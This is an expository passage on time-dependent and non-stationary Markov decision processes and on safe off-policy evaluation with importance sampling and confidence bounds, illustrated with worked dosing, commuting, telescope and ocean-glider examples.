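# Time-dependent Markov decision processes and safe off-policy evaluation when the dynamics change

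## Decision processes, logged data and confidence bounds

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. At each step a decision-maker observes a state, picks an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. The probabilities of each reward and next state depend only on the current state and action. MDPs are the usual starting point in reinforcement learning, the study of programs that improve their decisions from experience. A time-dependent MDP allows these probabilities, which are fixed in the standard model, to change over time. Off-policy evaluation uses data collected under one policy, or way of choosing actions, to estimate how well another would perform. Safe versions also give a bound with a known chance of error. The two subjects are connected because the data come from the past and the new policy will run in the future,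 when the probabilities may be different.

### The model and what stationarity assumes

An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $P(s'\mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function, a distribution of start states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run of the process from a start state to its end, and the trajectory is the list of states, actions and rewards along the way. The return of an episode is the discounted sum of its rewards,

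$$G=\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R_t ,$$

and the performance of a policy is its expected return, $\rho(\pi)=\mathbb{E}[G]$. For a diabetic patient, the state might hold recent glucose readings and meals, the action would be an insulin dose, the reward would fall as glucose leaves the healthy range, and one day could be one episode.

Stationarity consists of two assumptions, both stated in *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, 2015). The first is that, within an episode, the distributions of the next state and the reward, given the current state and action, are the same at every time step. The second is that the whole process stays the same from one episode to the next. Both allow for chance, so the same dose can have different effects on two similar days, as long as the probability of each effect stays the same.

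Thomas gives two cases where the between-episode assumption fails. A robot wears out, so data from its first month don't accurately describe how it behaves in its twelfth. Bacteria become resistant to a drug, so estimates based on earlier cases overstate how well the treatment works. He adds that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because without one, past data would provide no information about the future. A modeller can often make the within-episode assumption hold by including the time step in the state. Including the episode number makes the between-episode assumption hold formally, but it doesn't help with prediction because every future episode then consists of states with no data.

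### Judging a policy before running it

Suppose a doctor has prescribed insulin doses for some months and a program now proposes a different dosing rule. Running the new rule would test it, but a bad rule would harm patients while the evidence was being collected. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, list similar cases in automatic anaesthetic dosing, news recommendation and marketing.

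Their own main example is a system that chooses advertisements for visitors to a website, simulated from a large company's data. Mistakes here cost only money, but estimation is hard because clicks are rare. When the system picks between its two classes of advertisement at random, about 0.38% of steps bring a click, so most 20-step episodes contain none. A new policy may look better on such data only by chance, so the researchers want a confidence statement and not just an estimate.

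The policy that produced the log is called the behaviour policy, written $\beta$ here, and the policy being judged is the evaluation policy $\pi$. Averaging the logged returns estimates $\rho(\beta)$, but the evaluation needs $\rho(\pi)$. One could instead fit a model of the patient or the visitor and simulate $\pi$ in it. *Bootstrapping with Models* (Hanna, Stone and Niekum, 2016) takes this approach and acknowledges that the modeller has to guess where the log lacks some combination of state and action, and that if the true dynamics lie outside the family of models considered, more data does not eliminate the resulting error.

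### Importance sampling

The alternative needs no model of the dynamics. It goes back to a classical identity, which Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, brought to this problem. To find the mean of $x$ under a distribution $d$ from samples of another distribution $d'$, multiply and divide by $d'$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{d}[x]=\sum_x x\,d(x)=\sum_x x\,\frac{d(x)}{d'(x)}\,d'(x)=\mathbb{E}_{d'}\!\left[x\,\frac{d(x)}{d'(x)}\right].$$

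Now let $x$ be the return of a trajectory. The probability of a trajectory under $\pi$ is a product: the chance of the start state, then for each step the chance $\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$ of the action and the chances of the reward and next state that followed. Under $\beta$ the product is the same except for the action probabilities. In the ratio everything else cancels, and what remains is the importance weight

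$$w=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\beta(a_t\mid s_t)} .$$

The importance sampling estimate is the average of $wG$ over the logged episodes. It is unbiased, meaning that its expected value is exactly $\rho(\pi)$.

Because $P$ cancels, computing the weights requires only the action probabilities of both policies. The cancellation also holds if $P$ differs from one episode to the next, since the same factor appears in the numerator and denominator. In that case, each weighted return estimates how $\pi$ would have performed under the dynamics of that particular episode.

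A one-step example shows the arithmetic. There are two actions, A with reward 1 and B with reward 2.

| Action | Probability under $\beta$ | Probability under $\pi$ | Weight | Reward | Weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

The true performance of $\pi$ is $0.4\times1+0.6\times2=1.6$. The raw average of the log tends to $0.8\times1+0.2\times2=1.2$. The weighted average tends to $0.8\times0.5+0.2\times6=1.6$, which equals the true performance.

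However, each weighted reward is either 0.5 or 6, so none is close to 1.6. Their variance is 4.84, compared with 0.24 for the rewards from running $\pi$ itself. Even in this mild case, with one decision per episode, the log must therefore be about twenty times as long as a direct trial to give the same accuracy.

### The support condition

None of this works unless $\beta(a\mid s)>0$ wherever $\pi(a\mid s)>0$, meaning that the behaviour policy must sometimes take every action that $\pi$ can take in a given state. If $\beta$ always picked A in the example, every weight would be $0.4/1$ and the estimate would settle at 0.4, with no warning that most of the value of $\pi$ comes from an action missing from the log.

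The estimate is too low here because Thomas and colleagues scale returns to lie between 0 and 1, and when returns are non-negative, a missing action can only lower the estimate. Their lower bound therefore still holds when the support condition fails, though it may be far too low. An upper bound is not guaranteed to hold in that case.

Some authors impose a stronger condition. Precup and colleagues require a "soft" behaviour policy, which gives every action a positive probability in every state. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, require every such probability to exceed some fixed $c>0$, which also caps each single ratio at $1/c$. The operators of a recommender system can meet this condition by adding a little randomness and recording the probabilities. By contrast, a doctor who follows a protocol gives the same dose to every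 patient with the same readings, and even one who varies the dose does not record the probabilities. Medicine motivates much of this literature, but it fits the method's requirements less well than advertising does.

### Why long episodes are hard

The main weakness of the method is that the weights of successive steps multiply. If the two-action choice is repeated $H$ times in one episode, the weight of the episode still has mean 1, but the mean of its square doubles with every step, since $0.8\times0.5^2+0.2\times3^2=2$. The variance of the weight is therefore $2^H-1$, which is about a thousand at ten steps and a million at twenty.

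Most episodes have a weight close to zero. A typical log of twenty choices has sixteen As and four Bs, and its weight is $0.5^{16}\times3^4$, or about 0.0012. The average comes out right only because the very rare episodes with many Bs have enormous weights. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) proves that, under mild conditions on the process, the weight of a single episode shrinks to zero exponentially fast as the episode gets longer, while the variance of the estimate grows at least exponentially. The rate depends on how much the two policies differ.

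The same pattern appears in practice. Thomas and colleagues collected 100,000 trajectories of at most 20 steps from a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. Their upper bound on the weighted return was about $10^{9.4}$, but the largest value they observed was 316 and the average was 0.191.

Part of the waste is easy to remove. Ordinary importance sampling multiplies an early reward by ratios for actions that came after it and could not have affected it. Given everything up to step $t$, each later ratio has expected value $\sum_a \beta(a\mid s)\,\pi(a\mid s)/\beta(a\mid s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)=1$, so one can drop those ratios without changing the mean. This gives the per-decision estimate of Precup and colleagues,

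$$\hat\rho(\pi)=\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}R_t\prod_{l=0}^{t}\frac{\pi(a_l\mid s_l)}{\beta(a_l\mid s_l)} ,$$

which is also unbiased. Take two rounds of the example without discounting, and a log that reads A, then B. The ordinary estimate is $0.5\times3\times(1+2)=4.5$. The per-decision estimate is $0.5\times1+1.5\times2=3.5$. Over all possible logs the true value is 3.2 in both cases, and the variance falls from 48.24 to 24.12.

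The per-decision form does not always have lower variance. Liu and colleagues construct two-step problems in which its variance is higher, in one case 0.2448 against 0.12. The terms of the sum are correlated, and trimming the weights can disturb correlations that happened to cancel. The per-decision form can also still grow exponentially worse with the horizon. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Guo, Thomas and Brunskill, 2017) shows that its mean squared error can grow as $2^H$. Liu and colleagues find conditions under which the growth is only quadratic, for instance when the discount factor times the largest possible ratio is at most 1. With a largest ratio of 3, as in the example, the discount factor must be one third or less, so a reward two steps away counts for at most a ninth, and few real problems discount rewards that heavily.

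There are two other remedies, each with a drawback. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes. It is steadier than the ordinary form and converges to the right value, but it is biased. With a single logged episode, for example, it returns that episode's return, which estimates the value of the behaviour policy. Long horizons also remain a problem, since Guo and colleagues prove that it can need on the order of $2^H$ episodes to reduce its error by a constant factor. The second remedy replaces the product of ratios with a single ratio, which compares how often each policy reaches a given state and action at step $t$. If that ratio is known and bounded, Liu and colleagues show that the variance grows quadratically with the horizon under further regularity conditions. But the ratio depends on the dynamics and has to be estimated, usually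 by pooling many episodes that ran under the same dynamics. Such data are not available when the dynamics change from episode to episode, which is a fair reason for work on changing environments to keep the per-decision form and accept short episodes.

### What a confidence bound guarantees

An estimate with a variance like this is of little use alone. A one-sided lower confidence bound is a number $L(D)$, computed from the log $D$, such that

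$$\Pr\big(L(D)\le\rho(\pi)\big)\ge 1-\alpha .$$

Here $\alpha$ is the failure probability, the largest chance of a wrong bound that the user accepts, and $1-\alpha$ is the confidence level. The probability is taken over the possible logs, since a bound computed from one particular log is either right or wrong. If a hospital could repeatedly collect its records under the same conditions and compute the bound each time, at most a share $\alpha$ of the bounds would lie above the true performance.

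The guarantee has three limits. It concerns an average over episodes, so a policy whose average performance exceeds the bound can still harm an individual patient. It covers only a policy that someone fixed before looking at the data. As Chandak and colleagues point out, searching many policies for the one with the highest bound tends to find one that fits the noise in the log. The guarantee also holds only under the assumptions behind the calculation. If the bacteria have become resistant since the log was made, the stated 95% confidence applies only to the bacteria before they became resistant.

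A correct bound can also be useless. For example, when returns lie between 0 and 1, zero is a valid lower bound at every confidence level. Feng, Tang and colleagues (2021) therefore distinguish correctness from tightness in *Non-asymptotic Confidence Intervals of Off-policy Evaluation*. They give the example of a data set made of one transition copied many times, where adding more copies does not reduce the uncertainty.

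A bound has finite-sample validity if the inequality above holds for every number of episodes $n$, however small. It has asymptotic validity if the probability of a correct bound approaches $1-\alpha$ as $n$ grows, so the failure rate at any particular $n$ may be higher than $\alpha$. The bootstrap, which measures uncertainty by drawing new samples at random from the observed ones, typically gives only asymptotic validity. Hanna and colleagues call such bounds "semi-safe".

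Thomas compared finite-sample and asymptotic methods on artificial data with a long upper tail, like that of weighted returns. He computed nominal 95% lower bounds on samples of 5 to 2,000 points, with a million trials. The finite-sample bounds never failed, so they were far more conservative than the permitted 5% failure rate required. Bounds from Student's t-test, which treats the sample mean as roughly normal, were conservative on small samples, but their failure rate approached 5% as the samples grew. A refined bootstrap failed slightly more than 5% of the time. Hanna and colleagues report that bootstrapping, an asymptotic method, can reduce the data needed by an order of magnitude, and they note its good record in medical prediction.

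Upper bounds are less trustworthy than that experiment suggests. In the one-step example, a log of five episodes contains no B with probability $0.8^5$, about one third. All five weighted rewards are then 0.5, so every bootstrap sample has mean 0.5, and the 95% upper bound is 0.5 when the true value is 1.6. Even with thirteen episodes, this happens more than 5% of the time. The lower bound from the same log is also 0.5, which is valid because it is below the true value. Missing a rare large weight therefore makes a lower bound conservative but can push an upper bound below the true value, and a comparison between two policies may need both bounds.

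### Three meanings of "safe"

Researchers in this area use the word "safe" for three different properties.

Safety sometimes means that a policy must meet a minimum level of performance. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, the user chooses a fixed minimum and a failure probability in advance, and the algorithm returns a policy that performs below the minimum with at most that probability.

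Other work defines a safe change as one that leaves things no worse than a trusted policy would. Thomas's dissertation argues for this definition in medicine, where the benchmark is what doctors do now. Chandak and colleagues extend it to changing environments by requiring that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the new policy perform at least as well as the trusted one in a stated future episode. If the environment doesn't change, the trusted policy's past performance is a good guide to the benchmark, so this requirement is close to a fixed floor on performance. If the environment changes, the two requirements can differ. For example, a new policy can match a standard treatment that is losing its effect and still fall below any floor a hospital would accept. Both requirements also depend on the reward function, so a policy can meet them and still be unsafe if the reward is badly chosen.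 Thomas acknowledges this problem but leaves it open.

The remaining usage of "safe" concerns the policy's parameters and does not directly refer to returns. A policy often has numerical settings, such as the gains of an industrial controller, and engineers with an approximate model of the machine can work out which gains keep it stable. Safety then means keeping the settings inside this allowed set. Bou Ammar and colleagues take this approach for an agent that learns many tasks in succession. Their algorithm first optimises without the constraint and then projects the result back into the set. Chandak and colleagues object that this requires knowing the set beforehand. That requirement is reasonable for a controller with a few gains, but nobody may be able to specify the set for a neural network, or when the policy has to do better than an existing one.

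## Models whose rules depend on time

### Transitions, rewards and values with a time index

Chen and Allen (2025), in *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning*, let the rules change by adding a time index. They write $p_t(s',r\mid s,a)$ for the probability that taking action $a$ in state $s$ at time step $t$ leads to reward $r$ and next state $s'$.

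The values then need a time index too. Let $V_t^{\pi}(s)$ be the expected discounted reward that policy $\pi$ collects from time $t$ onward, starting in state $s$, and let $Q_t^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the same quantity when the first action is $a$. They satisfy

$$V_t^{\pi}(s)=\sum_a \pi_t(a\mid s)\,Q_t^{\pi}(s,a),\qquad Q_t^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_{s',r}p_t(s',r\mid s,a)\,\big(r+\gamma V_{t+1}^{\pi}(s')\big).$$

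This is the Bellman recursion. In a stationary MDP with no time limit, the same function $V$ appears on both sides, and a program finds it by updating its estimates repeatedly until they converge. With time-indexed values, the program can start at the end of the episode, where no reward remains, and work backwards, visiting each state once per time step. To find the best policy, it takes the largest $Q_t$ in each state instead of the average over actions.

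If the process has no end, one can approximate its values by picking a distant horizon $H$ and setting all values there to zero. When no reward exceeds $R$ in absolute value, the error at time $t$ is at most $\gamma^{H-t}R/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a horizon 500 steps away, the error is under 1% of the largest value any state could have. The memory needed for the tables grows in proportion to $H$.

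In a time-dependent model, a policy is a list $\pi_0,\pi_1,\pi_2,\dots$ with one decision rule per time step, and the best action in a given state can differ from one step to the next. The best action can also change over time when the model's rules are fixed, if the episode has a time limit. Near the end, there may be too few steps left to reach a large reward by a slow route.

### Clocks that restart and clocks that do not

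Whether the rules change within an episode or between episodes matters more for learning than anything in the equations above. When the rules change within an episode, they follow a clock that restarts with each episode. If a day is an episode, for example, the train timetable changes the rules in this way, because the 8:00 train runs again tomorrow. Changes between episodes follow the calendar, so they don't start over with each episode.

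Chen and Allen built a small test with a restarting clock. A robot on a grid eight cells wide and three high has to reach the opposite corner, and each step takes about 10 points off its score. Vents in columns 5, 6 and 7 blow the robot two, three or four cells back. The vents follow a six-step cycle. Column 5 is calm when the step number is a multiple of six, column 6 for the next four steps, and column 7 only for the last step. To make the shortest trip, which takes 12 steps, the robot has to be in column 5 at step 6, stay in column 6 from step 7 to step 10, and cross column 7 at step 11.

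Ordinary Q-learning, which keeps one running value estimate for each state and action, never learned to cross. A version with a separate estimate for each time step learned the 12-step trip. The published curves come from a single run per algorithm, but the failure was not bad luck, because the robot must spend four consecutive steps in column 6, which has only three cells. A rule with one fixed move per cell would bring the robot back to a cell it had just left, and it would repeat the same moves until the wind caught it.

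The time-indexed version could learn because the time step resets at the start of each episode. It needs many visits to each state at each time step, and each new episode goes through the same time steps again.

Off-policy evaluation also changes little when the clock restarts with each episode. The factors $p_t$ cancel in the importance weight just as a fixed $P$ does. Every episode runs through the same sequence of rules, so a policy has the same performance in each, and the analyst can average over all of them. The support condition is harder to meet, because it must hold at each time of day. For example, a log in which commuters take taxis only after 8:00 contains no data on taking a taxi at 7:30.

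### Boyan and Littman's time-dependent MDP

*Exact Solutions to Time-Dependent MDPs* (Boyan and Littman, 2000) gives a model and an exact solution method for planning when the timetable is known. Its motivating problem is a trip from home to work by car, bus and train. Earlier models covered parts of this problem. An ordinary MDP has random outcomes but steps of fixed length, and a semi-Markov decision process has steps of random length that don't depend on the time of day. In stochastic time-dependent networks, durations depend on the time of day, but the traveller always reaches the intended place. The time-dependent MDP allows both random destinations and random durations that depend on the time of day.

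A state is a pair $(x,t)$, where $x$ comes from a finite list, such as places, and $t$ is a real number, the clock time. An action leads to one of several outcomes $\mu$. Each outcome fixes the next place $x'_\mu$ and has a probability distribution $P_\mu$ for the time, which can be of two types:

- A relative distribution gives the duration. A drive that takes an hour whenever it starts is an example.
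- An absolute distribution gives the clock time of arrival. Trains work this way, since boarding early does not bring the passenger in any earlier.

The likelihood $L(\mu\mid x,t,a)$ of each outcome also depends on the time. In Boyan and Littman's example, a traveller who leaves home by 7:50 catches the 8:00 train, while one who leaves later misses it and is back home after 15 minutes. An outcome that starts at $t$ and lasts $\delta$ earns the reward $R(\mu,t,\delta)$. The agent may also wait, which Boyan and Littman call "dawdling", and earns $K(x,t)$ per unit of time while waiting.

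The values follow from four equations, without discounting:

$$\begin{aligned}
V(x,t)&=\sup_{t'\ge t}\Big(\int_t^{t'}K(x,u)\,du+\bar V(x,t')\Big),\\
\bar V(x,t)&=\max_a Q(x,t,a),\\
Q(x,t,a)&=\sum_\mu L(\mu\mid x,t,a)\,U(\mu,t),\\
U(\mu,t)&=\int P_\mu\,\big[R(\mu,t,t'-t)+V(x'_\mu,t')\big]\,dt'.
\end{aligned}$$

In the last line, $P_\mu$ stands for $P_\mu(t')$ if the distribution is absolute and $P_\mu(t'-t)$ if it is relative. The equations are easiest to read from the bottom up. $U$ is the value of an outcome, averaged over the possible arrival times. $Q$ is the value of an action, averaged over its outcomes. $\bar V$ is the value of taking the best action immediately, and $V$ is the value if the agent can first wait until the best time $t'$ to act.

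For each place, $V(x,t)$ is a curve over the day, and a computer cannot store an arbitrary curve exactly. Boyan and Littman restrict the model so that every curve has finitely many straight pieces. Rewards must be sums of piecewise linear functions of the start time, the arrival time and the duration. The likelihoods $L$ and the waiting rate $K$ must be piecewise constant, and the time distributions must be discrete, with a finite list of possible durations or arrival times.

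Each condition keeps the curves piecewise linear under one of the operations in the equations. Integrating a piecewise constant $K$ gives straight pieces. Multiplying a straight piece by a constant likelihood leaves it straight, whereas a likelihood with a slope would make it quadratic. The larger of two piecewise linear curves is also piecewise linear. With a discrete duration, the average over arrival times is a weighted sum of shifted copies of the next curve, so it is piecewise linear too. A duration spread evenly over an interval would produce quadratic pieces, and the degree would rise with every further round of the calculation. Boyan and Littman regard the discrete distributions as the most serious restriction. Real travel times vary continuously, so the modeller has to round them, and the solution is exact only for the rounded problem.

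### A missed train

An example with invented numbers illustrates the equations. A commuter earns a reward of 1 for reaching the office by 9:00, and the reward falls linearly to 0 at 10:00. The walk to the station takes 10 minutes with probability 0.8 and 20 minutes with probability 0.2. Trains leave at 8:00 and 9:00 and arrive at 8:50 and 9:50. A taxi from the station takes 40 minutes and costs 0.3. Driving from home takes 60 minutes, and parking costs 0.2.

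For a commuter at the station up to 8:00, the train is worth 1 and the taxi 0.7. A minute later the next train is worth $1-50/60\approx0.17$, while the taxi is still worth 0.7, so a commuter who has just missed the train should take the taxi. The taxi's value starts to fall at 8:20, and by 8:52 it has also dropped to 0.17. From then on it is better to wait for the 9:00 train, so the best action at the station changes twice within an hour.

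These values feed back into the decision at home.

| Leave home at | Walk to the station | Drive | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:40 | $0.8\times1+0.2\times1=1$ | 0.8 | Walk |
| 7:50 | $0.8\times1+0.2\times0.7=0.94$ | 0.8 | Walk |
| 7:55 | $0.8\times0.7+0.2\times0.7=0.7$ | 0.8 | Drive |

The option to wait matters if time at home is worth something, say 0.001 per minute. At 7:00 the commuter can stay for 40 minutes and then walk, for a total of $0.04+1=1.04$. Staying until 7:50 would give $0.05+0.94=0.99$, so the best time to leave is 7:40.

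A model that doesn't include time must assign one action to the station. If that action is the train, a commuter who arrives at 8:05 waits 55 minutes for a reward of 0.17. If it is the taxi, every commuter who arrives on time needlessly loses 0.3 in reward.

### Route planning and telescope schedules

Boyan and Littman tested their method on two larger problems and compared it with dividing time into bins and solving the result as an ordinary MDP. The binned version needs just one backward sweep because time only moves forward, but it stores a value for every state in every bin.

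The commuting problem covers a trip from San Francisco to NASA's Ames research centre, with 14 discrete states that combine location and observed traffic. The traveller should arrive by 9:00. The penalty for lateness grows until noon and is infinite afterwards, and minutes spent in traffic or on the train carry smaller penalties. In one state, the traveller is at a junction with heavy traffic and can either drive the rest of the way or drive to a station. Driving to the station is better only when a train leaves soon but still late enough for the traveller to catch it.

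The other problem is to schedule a telescope for a 13-hour night. Each target is visible only during its own window, the reward is proportional to the time spent viewing it, and moving and calibrating the telescope take random amounts of time. The waiting rate $K$ supplies the viewing reward, since "waiting" in a state means observing the target.

| Problem | Discrete states | Linear pieces in the solution | Values in the binned solution | Seconds, piecewise linear | Seconds, binned |
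|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commute | 14 | 651 | 5,054 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Telescope, 10 targets | 11 | 186 | 14,311 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Telescope, 25 targets | 26 | 716 | 33,826 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| Telescope, 50 targets | 51 | 1,252 | 66,351 | 6.3 | 34.5 |
| Telescope, 100 targets | 101 | 2,711 | 131,300 | 17.9 | 154.1 |

The piecewise linear method was four to thirteen times as fast on the telescope problem and slightly slower on the commute. The speed advantage depends on the width of the bins. Boyan and Littman used bins of a hundredth of an hour for the telescope, fine enough for the binned solution to be exact at its grid points. An astronomer who accepted an approximate schedule could use wider bins, which would remove much of the difference in speed. The memory saving is more robust, and with 100 targets it was nearly fifty to one.

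### Forecast currents as the transition function

In *A Solution to Time-Varying Markov Decision Processes*, Liu and Sukhatme (2016) model an underwater glider, using predicted ocean currents to supply the transition probabilities. They reserve "time-dependent" for models like Boyan and Littman's, where travel durations are random and depend on the current time. They call their own model "time-varying" because the probability of ending up in each place changes over time.

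The states are the cells of a grid on the ocean surface. The robot can head for any of the eight neighbouring cells or stay put. Its next position depends on its own motion and on the current, and Liu and Sukhatme treat both as normally distributed around a predicted value. Combining the two distributions for time $t$ gives a transition function $T_a(s,s',t)$.

To plan with this function, the robot has to know which forecast applies where. It will reach a distant cell only after some hours, and the current that matters there is the one at the time of arrival. But the time of arrival depends on the route, and the best route depends on the currents. Liu and Sukhatme break the circle by iteration:

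1. They estimate the travel time $t(s,s')$ between neighbouring cells from the distance and the expected speed, given the current.
2. They extend this to a distant cell $e$ with the equations $t(s,e)=\sum_{s'}T_a(s,s',t)\,\big(t(s,s')+t(s',e)\big)$, one for each starting cell. Together these form a linear system, and each distant cell needs its own.
3. They give each cell the transition probabilities that the forecast implies for its estimated time of arrival, and update the values and the policy with a Bellman step.
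4. The new policy changes the travel times, so they repeat the procedure until the results settle.

The method gives each cell a single arrival time, so the number of states stays the same as in an ordinary MDP. That arrival time is an expected value, and the plan ignores the spread around it. In the commuting example, the walk takes 12 minutes on average, so a planner that used only the average would conclude that leaving at 7:48 catches the train and is worth 1, when the true value is 0.94. The error should usually be smaller at sea because currents change gradually, while a train leaves at a single moment. Liu and Sukhatme acknowledge that the plan can become suboptimal if the time estimates are far off, for instance because the forecast is wrong.

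Liu and Sukhatme tested their planner in a glider simulator. An ordinary MDP that used the currents at the moment of departure did badly when the currents rotated or a vortex moved across the map. The more informative comparison was with a planner that also looks ahead in time but estimates arrival times only roughly. They built this planner from earlier work on time-dependent MDPs, dropping the piecewise linear restriction because arbitrary currents would violate it. Their own method produced shorter paths and travel times. It took about 15 seconds to plan with 1,000 states and about 50 seconds with 2,000.

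The simulator also used data from a regional ocean model that forecasts currents up to 72 hours ahead. The data come at three-hour intervals, and statistical interpolation filled the gaps. The competing method's path was good only at the beginning because its timing errors built up. These runs show that the paper's method can work with realistic currents, but it was not tested on a vehicle at sea, and the runs do not measure how much a wrong forecast would worsen the results.

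### A sequence of MDPs

A planner can learn the future rules from timetables and current forecasts, but research on evaluating policies from logs mostly deals with unannounced changes. The standard model in this research is the non-stationary MDP (NS-MDP), a sequence of MDPs $M_1,M_2,M_3,\dots$, one for each episode. In *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020), these MDPs share the same states, actions, discount factor and start-state distribution, and only the transition function $P_k$ and the reward function $R_k$ change with the episode number $k$.

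The abbreviation can mislead, since Chen and Allen write NSMDP, without the hyphen, for a process whose rules may change at every time step. In a sequence of MDPs, the rules stay fixed during an episode and change between episodes. This is a reasonable approximation for a motor that wears out over months if each episode lasts a day, but less reasonable if an episode lasts for weeks.

*Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) points out that most research covers changes in the transition and reward functions from episode to episode and pays little attention to changes in what the agent observes. A robot with a faulty position sensor, for example, faces a changed problem even though the physics around it is the same.

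In an NS-MDP, the performance of a fixed policy can change between episodes. Its performance in episode $k$ is $\rho_k(\pi)$, and the sequence $\rho_1(\pi),\rho_2(\pi),\dots$ is its performance trend. After $k$ episodes, the user wants to know $\rho_{k+\delta}(\pi)$, the performance in some future episode. Importance sampling still gives an unbiased estimate for each past episode, but the average of these estimates is an estimate of average past performance, which can differ from future performance. Suppose the performance of a treatment is 0.89 on the first day and falls by 0.01 each day. Its average over 30 days is 0.745, but its performance on day 31 is 0.59. More patients per day would narrow the confidence interval around 0.745 without correcting this error.

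### Passive, active and hybrid change

The cause of the change affects what can be learned about the trend from the log. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three cases. Change is passive if only outside factors cause it, active if it results from the agent's own past interactions, and hybrid if it has both causes. The change in a robot's motors is hybrid because they corrode with age, which is passive, and wear faster the more vigorously the robot moves, which is active. Health care is also hybrid, since hospitals and their equipment change over the decades and past treatments alter the health of the population.

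Formally, let $H_k$ be everything that happened in episode $k$. The next MDP then follows from a transition rule one level up,

$$\Pr\big(M_{k+1}=m'\mid M_k=m,\;H_k=h\big),$$

and change is passive when $h$ makes no difference to this probability. Actions always affect later states within an episode, even in a stationary MDP, and that does not count as active change. The term applies to effects that carry over into later episodes.

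Under passive change, the performance of $\pi$ would have followed the same trend whichever policy was running, so that trend can be estimated from a log collected under the behaviour policy $\beta$. Under active change, the trend depends on which policy was running. If $\beta$ drove the robot hard, estimates from the log describe how a gentler policy would have performed on motors that $\beta$ had worn down, so they need a further correction for the wear $\beta$ caused.

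### Putting the date into the state

One objection to all of these models is that a process with changing rules is just a stationary process with a badly chosen state. *Constructing Non-Markovian Decision Process via History Aggregator* (2025) makes the conversion by replacing each state $s_t$ with the pair $(t,s_t)$ and letting the new transition function apply the old rule for time $t$. The new process then has one fixed transition function. The same conversion works for active change if the state also records the condition of the motor.

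For planning with known rules, the objection is correct. The value of the pair $(t,s)$ in the converted process equals $V_t(s)$, so the conversion loses nothing, and Boyan and Littman's model is explicitly an MDP with the clock in the state. Liu and Sukhatme resist the conversion because time can't run backward and because dividing time into layers multiplies the number of states. Those are reasons to look for a more efficient algorithm, but they don't show that the conversion is wrong. One-way time can even help, since it lets the binned solver finish in a single sweep.

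The proof that time-indexed Q-learning converges assumes that the learner tries every action in every state at every time step infinitely often. The robot on the windy grid can do this because each time step, such as step 7, occurs again in every episode. If time is recorded as the date, each pair of date and state occurs at most once, and the learner has no data for future dates.

A log of past episodes cannot by itself give a useful lower confidence bound on future performance. Suppose two NS-MDPs are identical up to episode $k$. In the first, a drug keeps working, and the policy $\pi$ has performance 0.8 in the future episode. In the second, resistance sets in after episode $k$, and the performance is 0.1. The log $D$ covers only the first $k$ episodes, so it has the same distribution in both. A lower bound $L(D)$ that is valid in the second process must be at most 0.1 with probability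 at least $1-\alpha$, so the same is true in the first process, where the performance is 0.8. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the analyst rules out no future change, the performance could be zero, so a bound that is valid in every case must be zero or less with probability at least $1-\alpha$, however long the log is.

*Optimizing for the Future* also concludes, informally, that there is little hope if the change is arbitrary. Chandak and colleagues consider a variant of the objection that treats the whole history as one very long episode of a single large process. Methods for learning from one unending episode exist, but they assume that the process can always return to any of its states. Health records don't satisfy this assumption, because nobody can return to a past year.

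Prediction therefore needs an assumption that connects future episodes to past ones, such as that conditions repeat. On the windy grid, the step number matters only through its position in the six-step cycle, except close to the time limit, so a state that records this position recurs. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) studies a less regular case, in which a quantity that the agent cannot see drifts gradually and may return to earlier values. Old data become useful again when the quantity returns, provided that the agent can detect the return.

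When the dynamics don't repeat, one can instead limit how much they change. *Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Search* (2024) assumes an upper bound on the total change in the transition function between training and use. In a robust MDP, the planner prepares for an adversary who picks the transition probabilities from a set fixed in advance. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) explains that if the adversary may pick again in each period, the modeller must also specify what the adversary observes before picking, for example the current state but not yet the action. These limits support worst-case guarantees, which become weak when the set of allowed transition probabilities is large.

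Forecasting requires some regularity in the direction of the change, in addition to a limit on the change. *Generalized Kalman filter based temporal difference reinforcement learning* (2026) treats the value of each state as a random process, with one parameter for how strongly successive values correlate and a random term for what past values cannot predict. *Optimizing for the Future* assumes that transitions and rewards vary smoothly enough that no policy's performance jumps, and formalizes this as a bound on how fast performance can drift. Chandak and colleagues allow jumps but require the way performance changes to stay fixed.

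Logged data can be evidence against any of these assumptions, for instance if it contains a sudden jump where the analyst expected smooth change. But it cannot show that the assumption will hold next month, because the records look the same whether a drug will keep working or is about to fail.

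## Confidence bounds when every episode follows the same rules

*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas et al.) derives a lower confidence bound that is valid for finite samples, provided that the episodes are independent and the evaluation policy $\pi$ has the same performance in each of them. The rules may still change between steps within an episode, as they do under a daily timetable.

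### Weighted returns as independent samples

Suppose a log contains $n$ episodes with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Multiplying each return $G_i$ by its importance weight $w_i$ gives $X_i=w_iG_i$, which has mean $\rho(\pi)$. If the episodes are independent, so are the $X_i$, and evaluating the policy becomes the standard statistical problem of bounding a mean from $n$ independent samples.

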